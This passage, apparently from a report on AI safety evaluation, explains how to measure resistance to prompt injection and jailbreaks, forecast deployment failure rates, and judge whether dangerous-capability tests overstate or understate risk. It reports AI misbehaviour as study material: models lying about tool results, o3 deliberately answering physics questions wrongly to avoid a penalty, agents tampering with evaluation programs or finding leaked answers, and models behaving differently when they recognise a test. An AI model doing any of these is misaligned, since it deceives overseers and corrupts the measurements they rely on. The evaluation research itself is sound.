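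General capability is only a proxy for resistance to attack. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their capability scores implied, probably because of their safety training. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a weak correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success. With only 13 models, this could easily be due to chance. Their data came from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate AI agents through outside material such as emails. The 13 models also covered a narrower range of capability than the targets in Panfilov and colleagues' study, which would weaken any correlation. Estimating each system's resistance from attacks on it is safer than inferring it from a capability benchmark.

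Effort is harder to model. One option is to assume that each doubling of the hours spent adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, then check this against records of when each success occurred. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the chance of success per attempt stayed about constant. But that pattern comes from a changing group of participants, and one person's results could level off sooner. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose recording a separate curve for each red-teamer, showing how the number of harmful requests the system fulfilled varies with time spent.

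### Two kinds of anchor

If one team attacks system X and succeeds on 10% of attempts, and another team attacks system Y and succeeds on 20%, Y may be weaker or its attackers may be better. The success rates alone don't show which, just as scores on two exam forms taken by different groups don't show whether one form was easier or one group was stronger.

Having every team also attack the same fixed reference system solves this problem. Suppose X's team succeeds on 30% of attempts against the reference system and Y's team on 50%, with the same goals and time limits. In log-odds, X's team does 1.35 units worse on X (10%) than on the reference system, and Y's team does 1.39 units worse on Y (20%). The two systems are therefore about equally resistant, and Y's rate is higher because its attackers are more skilled. If Y's team attacked X, its expected success rate would be about 21%. This calculation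 assumes that the goals are equally difficult and neither team has a special advantage against one of the systems.

The other kind of anchor is a fixed set of attacks that the evaluator reruns on every system. It holds the attackers constant and is easy to repeat, but it doesn't measure how well people adapt to a new system. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran them on 15 models. Success rates ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B.

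These figures depend on how the researchers chose the attacks. Every attack had already beaten at least one model, and most came from successes against weaker models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A set with more attacks like those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 would give higher rates for nearly every model. The models' ranking can also change. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to attack in the competition, but at least two others had higher rates on the fixed set. Some attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the models they had originally beaten, so each anchor attack needs several runs.

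Many attacks are useless as anchors because they beat no system. *APort Vault* (2026) reports the results of replaying 2,809 attacks on 14 models to see whether AI agents would make unauthorised payments. Only 10 single-turn and 73 multi-turn attacks beat any model, and none beat more than five models. By contrast, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that successful attacks often worked on other models as well. Attacks that aim for an unauthorised payment may be less likely to transfer between models. The evaluator should choose attacks that beat some systems but not others.

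Attacks lose their value as anchors once developers train their defences on them. This is anchor drift in the opposite direction from a leaked exam question, because the attacks become harder. Suppose the old attacks now succeed on 2% of attempts against a system, while new attacks of the same original difficulty succeed on 20%. Using only the old attacks would overestimate the system's resistance by 2.5 units on the log-odds scale. This need not mean the developer did anything wrong, since fixing known weaknesses is a purpose of red-teaming. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks that had succeeded against its models so that it could fix the weaknesses, and they plan regular competitions to collect new attacks.

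Keeping attacks secret and replacing them regularly helps here, as it does with benchmark anchors. Running old and new attacks on an unchanging reference system shows whether they are equally difficult. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers train on red-team queries only to patch specific vulnerabilities, so that the defences don't become specialised against one team. Teams that practise on the reference system will seem more skilled than they are against unfamiliar systems, which makes it a weaker anchor.

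Comparing a system's safety with and without attacks does not replace these anchors. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports how much the share of acceptable responses falls under attack. A system that falls from 99% to 85% loses 14 points, while one that falls from 80% to 75% loses only five but is less safe both before and after. The paper therefore treats ordinary safety and resistance to attack as separate properties.

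### How many attackers, and what they want

Even a perfect estimate of resistance is not enough to predict the number of successful attacks without information about the attackers. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, summed over each kind of attacker and goal.

Suppose that in one month a shop's casual customers make 1,000 attempts to get a false refund, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and two skilled fraudsters make 200 attempts each, with a 2% chance per attempt. The shop can expect one success from the casual customers and eight from the fraudsters, or nine in 1,400 attempts, a rate of 0.64%. If casual attempts rise to 10,000, the expected number of successes doubles to 18, but the rate falls to 0.17%, which would look like better security to anyone watching only the rate.

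The competition results also show that attacks can rarely succeed per attempt yet still succeed in many scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but those roughly 60 successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios. Success rates for individual models ranged up to 8.5% per attempt, and against some models participants succeeded at least once in every scenario.

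Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading these rates as frequencies of real attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results. But participants had only one turn to influence the agent, so attackers who can adapt over a longer exchange could succeed more often.

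Real attackers may also have different goals from the red team. If half of the red team's attempts on the shop seek false refunds and 1% of those succeed, while the other half seek other customers' personal data and 10% succeed, its overall success rate is 5.5%. If 95% of real attempts seek refunds and the rest seek personal data, the same success rates for each goal give an expected overall rate of 1.45%. The attempts to get personal data may still matter more, because a data leak can cost far more than a refund.

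For misuse that takes weeks or months, Clymer and colleagues replace the chance per message with the chance that a person's whole project succeeds:

expected yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of projects a year, D is the expected damage from a successful project, p(t) is the chance of success after a person has spent time t, and f(t) describes how much time people spend. Suppose ten people start a project each year. Eight give up after a month, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and two continue for a year, each with a 2% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.048 a year, and the two who continue account for more than 80% of it.

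Safeguards count as lost time in this calculation. If getting around them takes half of each person's time, a year's work gives the same chance of success as six months' work without them. The evaluator finds the harm that the AI system adds by subtracting the harm expected if nobody had access to it.

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more capable than the average novice attacker and have at least the same resources, so that any error makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. This advantage can shrink after release, when many more people look for weaknesses and may publish what they find. Attempts are then no longer independent, because one attacker's discovery helps the others. In the competition, a group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, risk crossed the acceptable limit three months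 after a general method of evading the safeguards appeared. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, so the three-month figure is only illustrative.

The number of attempts is often the least certain input, because failed attacks leave few public records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) illustrates this with a criminal group that needs about 12 ransom payments a year. If 10% of its attacks succeed technically and 30% of those lead to payment, it must make 400 attacks. But 800 attacks with a 5% technical success rate would also produce 12 payments, so the number of payments isn't enough to determine which pair is right. If AI raised the technical success rate by five percentage points, the forecast would rise to 18 payments with 400 attacks and 24 with 800.

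Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The shop has an easier task because it can count the failed attempts in its own chat records and sort them by goal. OpenAI has tried to estimate failure rates in production from results on adversarial prompts.

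## Using production conversations to predict failure rates

OpenAI's adversarial test set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real ChatGPT messages that once led one of its models to misbehave. OpenAI publishes how often each new model answers them unsafely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) converted these scores into forecasts of failure rates among ordinary users. They compared these forecasts with those from Deployment Simulation, a method that replays ordinary conversations with an unreleased model.

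### Calibrating hard prompts against deployment

Models fail on Challenging Prompts far more often than in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty. GPT-5.2 answered 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent crime unsafely. In production, meaning real use by the public, it gave such answers in about 13 of every 100,000 replies, a rate almost 600 times lower.

To convert one rate into the other, Williams and colleagues assumed a straight line between their logarithms:

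log(production rate) = α × log(unsafe rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

They fitted a separate line for each kind of misbehaviour, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then entered GPT-5.4's score to get its forecast. Each prediction link is therefore estimated from only three models. For non-violent crime, the published figures give an α of about 0.8, so halving the unsafe rate on the hard prompts lowers the forecast by about 43%.

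GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers add half a failure to each count. The forecast was 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. If a model no longer fails on a set of prompts, that set can't show how often the model still fails elsewhere.

Two of the other lines, those for sexual content and violent crime, slope the wrong way because the earlier models that did worse on the hard prompts did better in production. GPT-5.4 scored worse than its predecessors on the sexual-content prompts, so the line predicted a low production failure rate of 53.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was 110.2, the highest of the four models. Three unrelated points fall in fully reversed order one time in six, so the slopes may be due to chance.

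### Replaying conversations with a new model

Deployment Simulation needs no such conversion. It has five steps.

1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
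4. **Grade and forecast.** A language model with fixed instructions labels each reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the developer applies the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compares the rates.

The online shop could do this with last month's refund chats. If 12 of 2,000 regenerated replies promise a refund that the policy forbids, the forecast failure rate is 0.6% of replies, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 1.0%. This rate is per reply, so the rate per customer is higher.

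Forecasting from a benchmark requires linking two unlike tests, which takes a common scale and an estimate of how hard the deployment tasks are. Production conversations are a random sample of the deployment tasks themselves, so a simple proportion is enough to estimate the failure rate. Apart from sampling error, the method is approximate because users wrote their messages to the older model, the replay stops after one reply, and tools may not behave as they do in the live product. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

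The check after release can't reveal a faulty grader, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5 of 100,000 replies, and the grader flags those 5 plus 10 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 15 per 100,000. If a new model halves the true rate but the grader still flags 10 harmless replies, the measured rate falls only to 12.5. A forecast of 12.5 would then look exactly right, even though most of the flagged replies were harmless.

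### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

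The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a tool. The researchers made their forecasts for the three earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

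### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

The easiest forecast to check is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across three launches, harmful-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model had answered any of those prompts unsafely, so the scores were tied and predicted no direction of change. The researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

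A developer also can't know before release which changes will turn out to be large. A more practical test is to take the cases where the simulation predicted a large change. According to the published rates, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 10 of the 12 such cases, which is still useful for a launch decision.

### Predicting the rates themselves

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of behaviour and launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

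Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 would also have put the behaviours in roughly the right order. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

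The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change, and the data did not support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average (p = 0.66, where values below 0.05 usually count as evidence). The table shows some of its successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, from Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4, from simulation | GPT-5.4, actual |
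|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent crime | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. A forecast of no change would have missed this increase. The simulation also forecast that fabricated facts would become much rarer, but they became slightly more common.

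The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The simulation predicted a large improvement, but the behaviour had become three times as common. The largest error from assuming no change was a factor of about 5, for extremism. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

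They also report that the simulation beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Much of this contrast follows from how they divided the cases, because the assumption of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and fairly accurate in the second.

The simulation did better against the log-log conversion of Challenging Prompts, with more accurate forecasts for 6 of the 9 behaviours both methods covered (p = 0.047). That result is also fragile, since p was 0.13 with the forecasts from before the release. It was 0.006 with the April forecasts, but the researchers found a mistake in their conversion after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it made the conversion more accurate. They therefore don't treat the final result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

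### Unfaithful environments and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product or because users have changed what they ask. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's production conversations with the same model after its release. This replay used the same model and conversations as production, so any difference in failure rates comes from the environment. The original forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations, so comparing it with this replay shows the effect of the change in conversations.

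Suppose a behaviour occurs at a rate of 30 in production, 10 when the model replays its own conversations and 12 when it replays older ones. The environment lowers the forecast by a factor of 3, and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.2. The errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with software that differed from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its software but can't control what users ask. Still, the 2.5 figure comes from one launch, and a model with major new abilities could change users' requests much more.

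Before release, the developer can replay the current model's own conversations and use the result to correct the forecast for the new model, which has no production conversations of its own to replay. The current model serves as an anchor because it appears both in the simulation and in production. GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 56.0 in production but only 37.6 in a replay of its own conversations. The replay with GPT-5.4 gave 36.5. Multiplying this by 56.0/37.6 gives a forecast of 54.4, which is closer than the uncorrected 36.5 to the actual rate of 63.4. Across the nine harmful-content behaviours that both methods covered, the correction would have reduced the average error for GPT-5.4 only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. The correction also assumes that the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally.

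Using more recent conversations may also help. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The researchers sampled from a long period and now think the latest weeks might have been better.

### Models that can recognise a test

Traditional evaluations violate the equal-conditions requirement if a model can tell them apart from real use. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete records to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each one came from an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for discussion of how people would oversee or judge its behaviour.

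| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional evaluations included SWE-bench, a mathematics competition and alignment tests. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py, identified most of them as tests. Many of the real conversations the model misclassified came from users who were testing it informally or wanted help with schoolwork.

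OpenAI reported in March 2026 that awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of some alignment tests, although a model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI also found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

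The direction of the effect is hard to predict. A model might behave better when it suspects a test, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar production situations, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six behaved worse in the evaluations, so these tests overstated the real risk.

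Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose shifted their success rates substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose shifted the rates in the opposite direction. The gap between evaluation and production was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B, which complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a request was testing its ability than when it reasoned that the request was testing its limits.

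The effect of test awareness on a score depends on what the model thinks the test is for, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. One remedy that *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* discusses is making the test resemble deployment, which avoids the need for a correction. Replayed conversations come close to deployment conditions for chat, at least for GPT-5.2.

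### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent that edits files and sends network requests is much harder to replay. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the evaluation is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its programming agent, Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model:

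- the record of the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool requests and responses
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then had to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated session. It chose the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the simulating model were both GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed flaws that another model would detect. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, which gave misbehaviour rates similar to those in the real sessions.

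OpenAI has continued to use the method on newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a forecast based on simulated Codex sessions, and *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists deployment simulation among OpenAI's current methods.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't see ChatGPT's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour, they were right 64% of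 the time.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to show whether a new model is slightly safer. Errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours involving agents and tools, which is unsurprising since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

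Auditors also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which helps to distinguish a lie from a mistake. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Because WildChat is public, it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. For the 11 models tested with both methods, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether everyday chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or whether both rankings mainly reflect ordinary faults. GPT-5.4 may also be biased towards other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison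 with o3 as the judge changed little, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share this bias.

### Oversampling for rare failures

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If it doesn't appear, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 in a million, 30 times the true rate.

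The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, which is evidence against new behaviours above that rate if the assumption holds. Support for the assumption is thin because it comes from one retrospective success, in which the audit detected calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

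Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a filter marks 1% of the shop's conversations as risky, for instance because the customer mentions a lawyer or a stolen card. Suppose also that the model makes a serious error in 1 in 1,000 risky conversations and 1 in a million others, or about 1.1 per 100,000 overall. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one error, so the estimated error rate would have a standard error about as large as the estimate.

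If the shop instead samples 50,000 risky and 50,000 other conversations, it can expect about 50 errors, nearly all of them in the risky group. The raw rate of 50 per 100,000 is far too high, so the shop weights each group by its real share of conversations:

0.01 × 50/50,000 + 0.99 × 0/50,000 = 0.00001, or 1 per 100,000

The standard error from the risky group is about 0.14 per 100,000, compared with about 1 per 100,000 for the random sample. Challenging Prompts are also a sample of risky cases, but reweighting them this way requires knowing what share of real conversations each prompt represents.

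The filter is the weak point of this method. Even if the shop finds no errors in 50,000 ordinary conversations, the error rate in such conversations could be as high as 6 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, several times the shop's estimate. A single error in that group would triple the estimate to about 3 per 100,000. The shop should therefore keep sampling conversations that the filter marks as safe and report the upper limit along with the estimate.

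Reweighting also can't reveal failures that depend on an ability or tool absent from all past conversations. If the next refund model is the first that can send bank transfers, last month's chats contain no transfers to test it on. The shop would have to write test cases for that feature itself.

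## Finding out whether a dangerous-capability evaluation overstates or understates risk

OpenAI could check its ChatGPT forecasts because ordinary failures appear within weeks of a release. A forecast that an AI system will help someone break into a power company's network is much harder to check, because such attacks are rare and attackers don't report what they did. An evaluator can still learn a lot about whether the forecast is likely to be too high or too low.

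### Signed error

The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. When both are levels of risk, a positive error means the evaluation was conservative and overstated the risk, and a negative error means it was optimistic and understated the risk. Absolute errors, such as the typical factor of 1.5 for OpenAI's simulations, don't show the direction of the error, even though the two mistakes have very different consequences. An optimistic evaluation can lead a company to release a dangerous system, and a conservative one can lead it to withhold a useful system.

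A dangerous-capability evaluation usually supports two forecasts, one of what the system can do and one of how much harm will follow. One forecast can be too low while the other is too high. Suppose an evaluator expects an AI agent to break into 20% of the company networks it attacks, and expects half of those break-ins to cause a serious outage, so the forecast is a serious outage in 10% of attacks. In use, the agent breaks into 40% of networks, but defenders notice most intrusions and only a tenth of them cause a serious outage, so the actual outage rate is 4% of attacks.

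The forecast overstated harm by 6 percentage points but understated capability by 20. Anyone who compared only the 10% forecast with the 4% observed rate would wrongly conclude that the evaluator had exaggerated the agent's abilities. That mistake could lead the defenders to cut back their monitoring, and if half of break-ins then cause an outage again, the outage rate will rise to 20%.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the difference between the two forecasts. It defines the harm as a severe cyber-attack on critical infrastructure, or a broader shift of advantage from defenders to attackers. The evaluators tested the model, Beam, on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a system must exploit a security flaw to obtain hidden text. They judged its offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded". A forecast of harm would need evidence about attackers, targets and defences in addition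 to this finding about capability.

### One-way tests

Many dangerous-capability evaluations use a task that is easier than the real threat. If an agent can't exploit a known flaw on an undefended computer, it almost certainly can't break into a defended network, where it would have to do that and more. An agent that can exploit the flaw may still fail on the network, which adds obstacles that the test left out, so passing the test is much weaker evidence of danger than failing it is of safety.

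Suppose an evaluator initially gives a model a 20% chance of being able to carry out the real attack. A model with that ability would pass the easier test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the probability from 20% to 3%, while a pass raises it only to 28%.

A failed test is reassuring only if the model had a fair attempt. If poor tools lower the two pass rates to 70% and 40%, a failure leaves a probability of 11%, almost four times as high as before. The tested skill must also be necessary for the harm. METR (2026) found a gap between the two in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, and that this could contribute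 to the same danger. A model could therefore fail a test of full automation and still add to the risk.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, relying partly on its own later tests of the model. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, including a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the conclusion does not extend to Claude Mythos Preview. One model's failure on a test does not show that a more capable successor would also fail, so the successor has to be tested separately.

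Companies have also had to act on passing scores that are weak evidence of real-world risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These results removed a reason to believe that novices would fail, but did not show that they would succeed.

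### Errors that understate risk

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or computing budget. An attacker who puts in more effort than the evaluator will get better results than the evaluator did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* collects examples from step-by-step records of agents' work. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%.

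Faults in tasks and scoring also lower results. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On τ-Bench Airline, where an agent serves simulated airline customers, the paper finds that faulty and ambiguous tasks understated leading agents' performance by nearly 50%. That score counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, so it is very sensitive to such faults. If a faulty simulated customer ruined one attempt in ten, even a perfect agent would succeed in all five only 59% of the time.

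Evaluators also commonly score a refusal as a failure. This may be right for forecasting ordinary use, but someone who gets around the refusal can use whatever ability the model has. To measure what the model can do, an evaluator has to test a version that doesn't refuse, or count refusals separately.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect. In one recorded case, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer incorrectly on purpose. A model has to suspect it is being tested to do this, and GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all traditional evaluations when asked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities and are more aware of being tested than the company believes. Either would make the report's assessment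 too optimistic.

### How much a larger budget changes the result

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) directly measures how the computing budget affects the results of agents that attack or defend computer systems. It takes completed runs and applies lower budgets afterwards. A run that needed $2 to succeed counts as a failure under a $1 limit, so one set of runs gives results for every smaller budget.

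On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, success rose with the money and tokens (pieces of text the model reads or writes) available for each task, though the effect varied widely. A larger budget typically allowed longer exploration, more commands and more chances to recover from errors. However, extra spending did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark where agents investigated attacks as defenders. If this pattern is general, testing with a small budget understates agents' ability to attack more than their ability to defend, and makes the balance between the two look safer than it is.

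Some models gain little from a larger token limit, even on attack tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used simulated token limits to study two models. One regularly used up its tokens, but a much larger limit would have barely improved its score on Cybench, perhaps because it was using tokens without getting closer to a solution. Reaching a limit is therefore weak evidence that the limit caused the failure.

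*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites other work in which cyber agents' scores kept rising by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks with $1 of tokens per task, 32% with $10 and 44% with $100. An evaluator who stopped at $1 would report 20%, but an attacker spending $1,000 per task might reach 56% if the trend continues, or stay near 44% if it levels off.

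Imposing budget limits after a run can't show what would happen above the largest budget tried, and an agent told at the start that its budget was small might have worked differently. The evaluator should therefore run at least a few tasks at the attacker's budget in the threat model.

### Errors that overstate risk

Leaked answers make a system look more capable than it is. Cyber agents have found the hidden text for capture-the-flag challenges in online blogs, and web-browsing agents have looked up answers in the benchmark's own data. Other agents have looked up a project's future code in its version history, or changed the evaluation program to record a success. Such an agent has not shown the skill the task was meant to test. Tampering with an evaluation may still signal a different risk, losing control of the agent, so the evaluator should remove the run from the capability score and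 report it separately.

Lenient grading has the same effect. The two judges in the jailbreaking study by Nguyen and colleagues disagreed so widely that whether a system looked dangerous could depend on which judge was used.

Expert help can get a system past obstacles that would stop a novice. Kapoor and colleagues let people step in when their app-publishing agent got stuck. That was reasonable for studying what the agent could do, but an attacker without similar help might not have got past the first obstacle. The evaluator should record every hint and intervention, then decide which ones the attacker in the threat model would also have.

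Tests also leave out practical steps. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent knows that a flaw exists and gets confirmation when it succeeds, while a real intruder must choose a target, avoid detection and turn access into damage. In biology, written questions don't test bench work, which researchers have studied in a wet-laboratory trial.

### Reading agents' logs to find the direction

A pass or a failure can have several of these causes, and the score doesn't show which. The evaluator has to read the logs, which record the agent's instructions, actions, results and, where available, reasoning.

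Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs. The logs show that it found a leaked answer in 6 of the passes, and that a broken tool or a refusal ended 15 of the failures. The agent succeeded fairly in 34 runs and could have succeeded in up to 55 without these faults. Dropping the 21 faulty runs gives 34 out of 79, or 43%, which assumes that those tasks were as hard as the rest. It is better to fix the tasks and rerun them.

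The evaluator needs to read passes as carefully as failures. In this example, checking only the failures would raise the score to 40 out of 85, or 47%, while checking only the passes would lower it to 34 out of 94, or 36%. A developer has a reason to investigate failures when trying to show strong performance, and passes when trying to show that a model is safe.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a use of this method before a release. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but the review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that the capability results and the monitoring were not misleading. The method requires access to the model's reasoning and works less well if a model can do the relevant thinking without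 writing it down.

### Looking for underperformance in the pattern of answers

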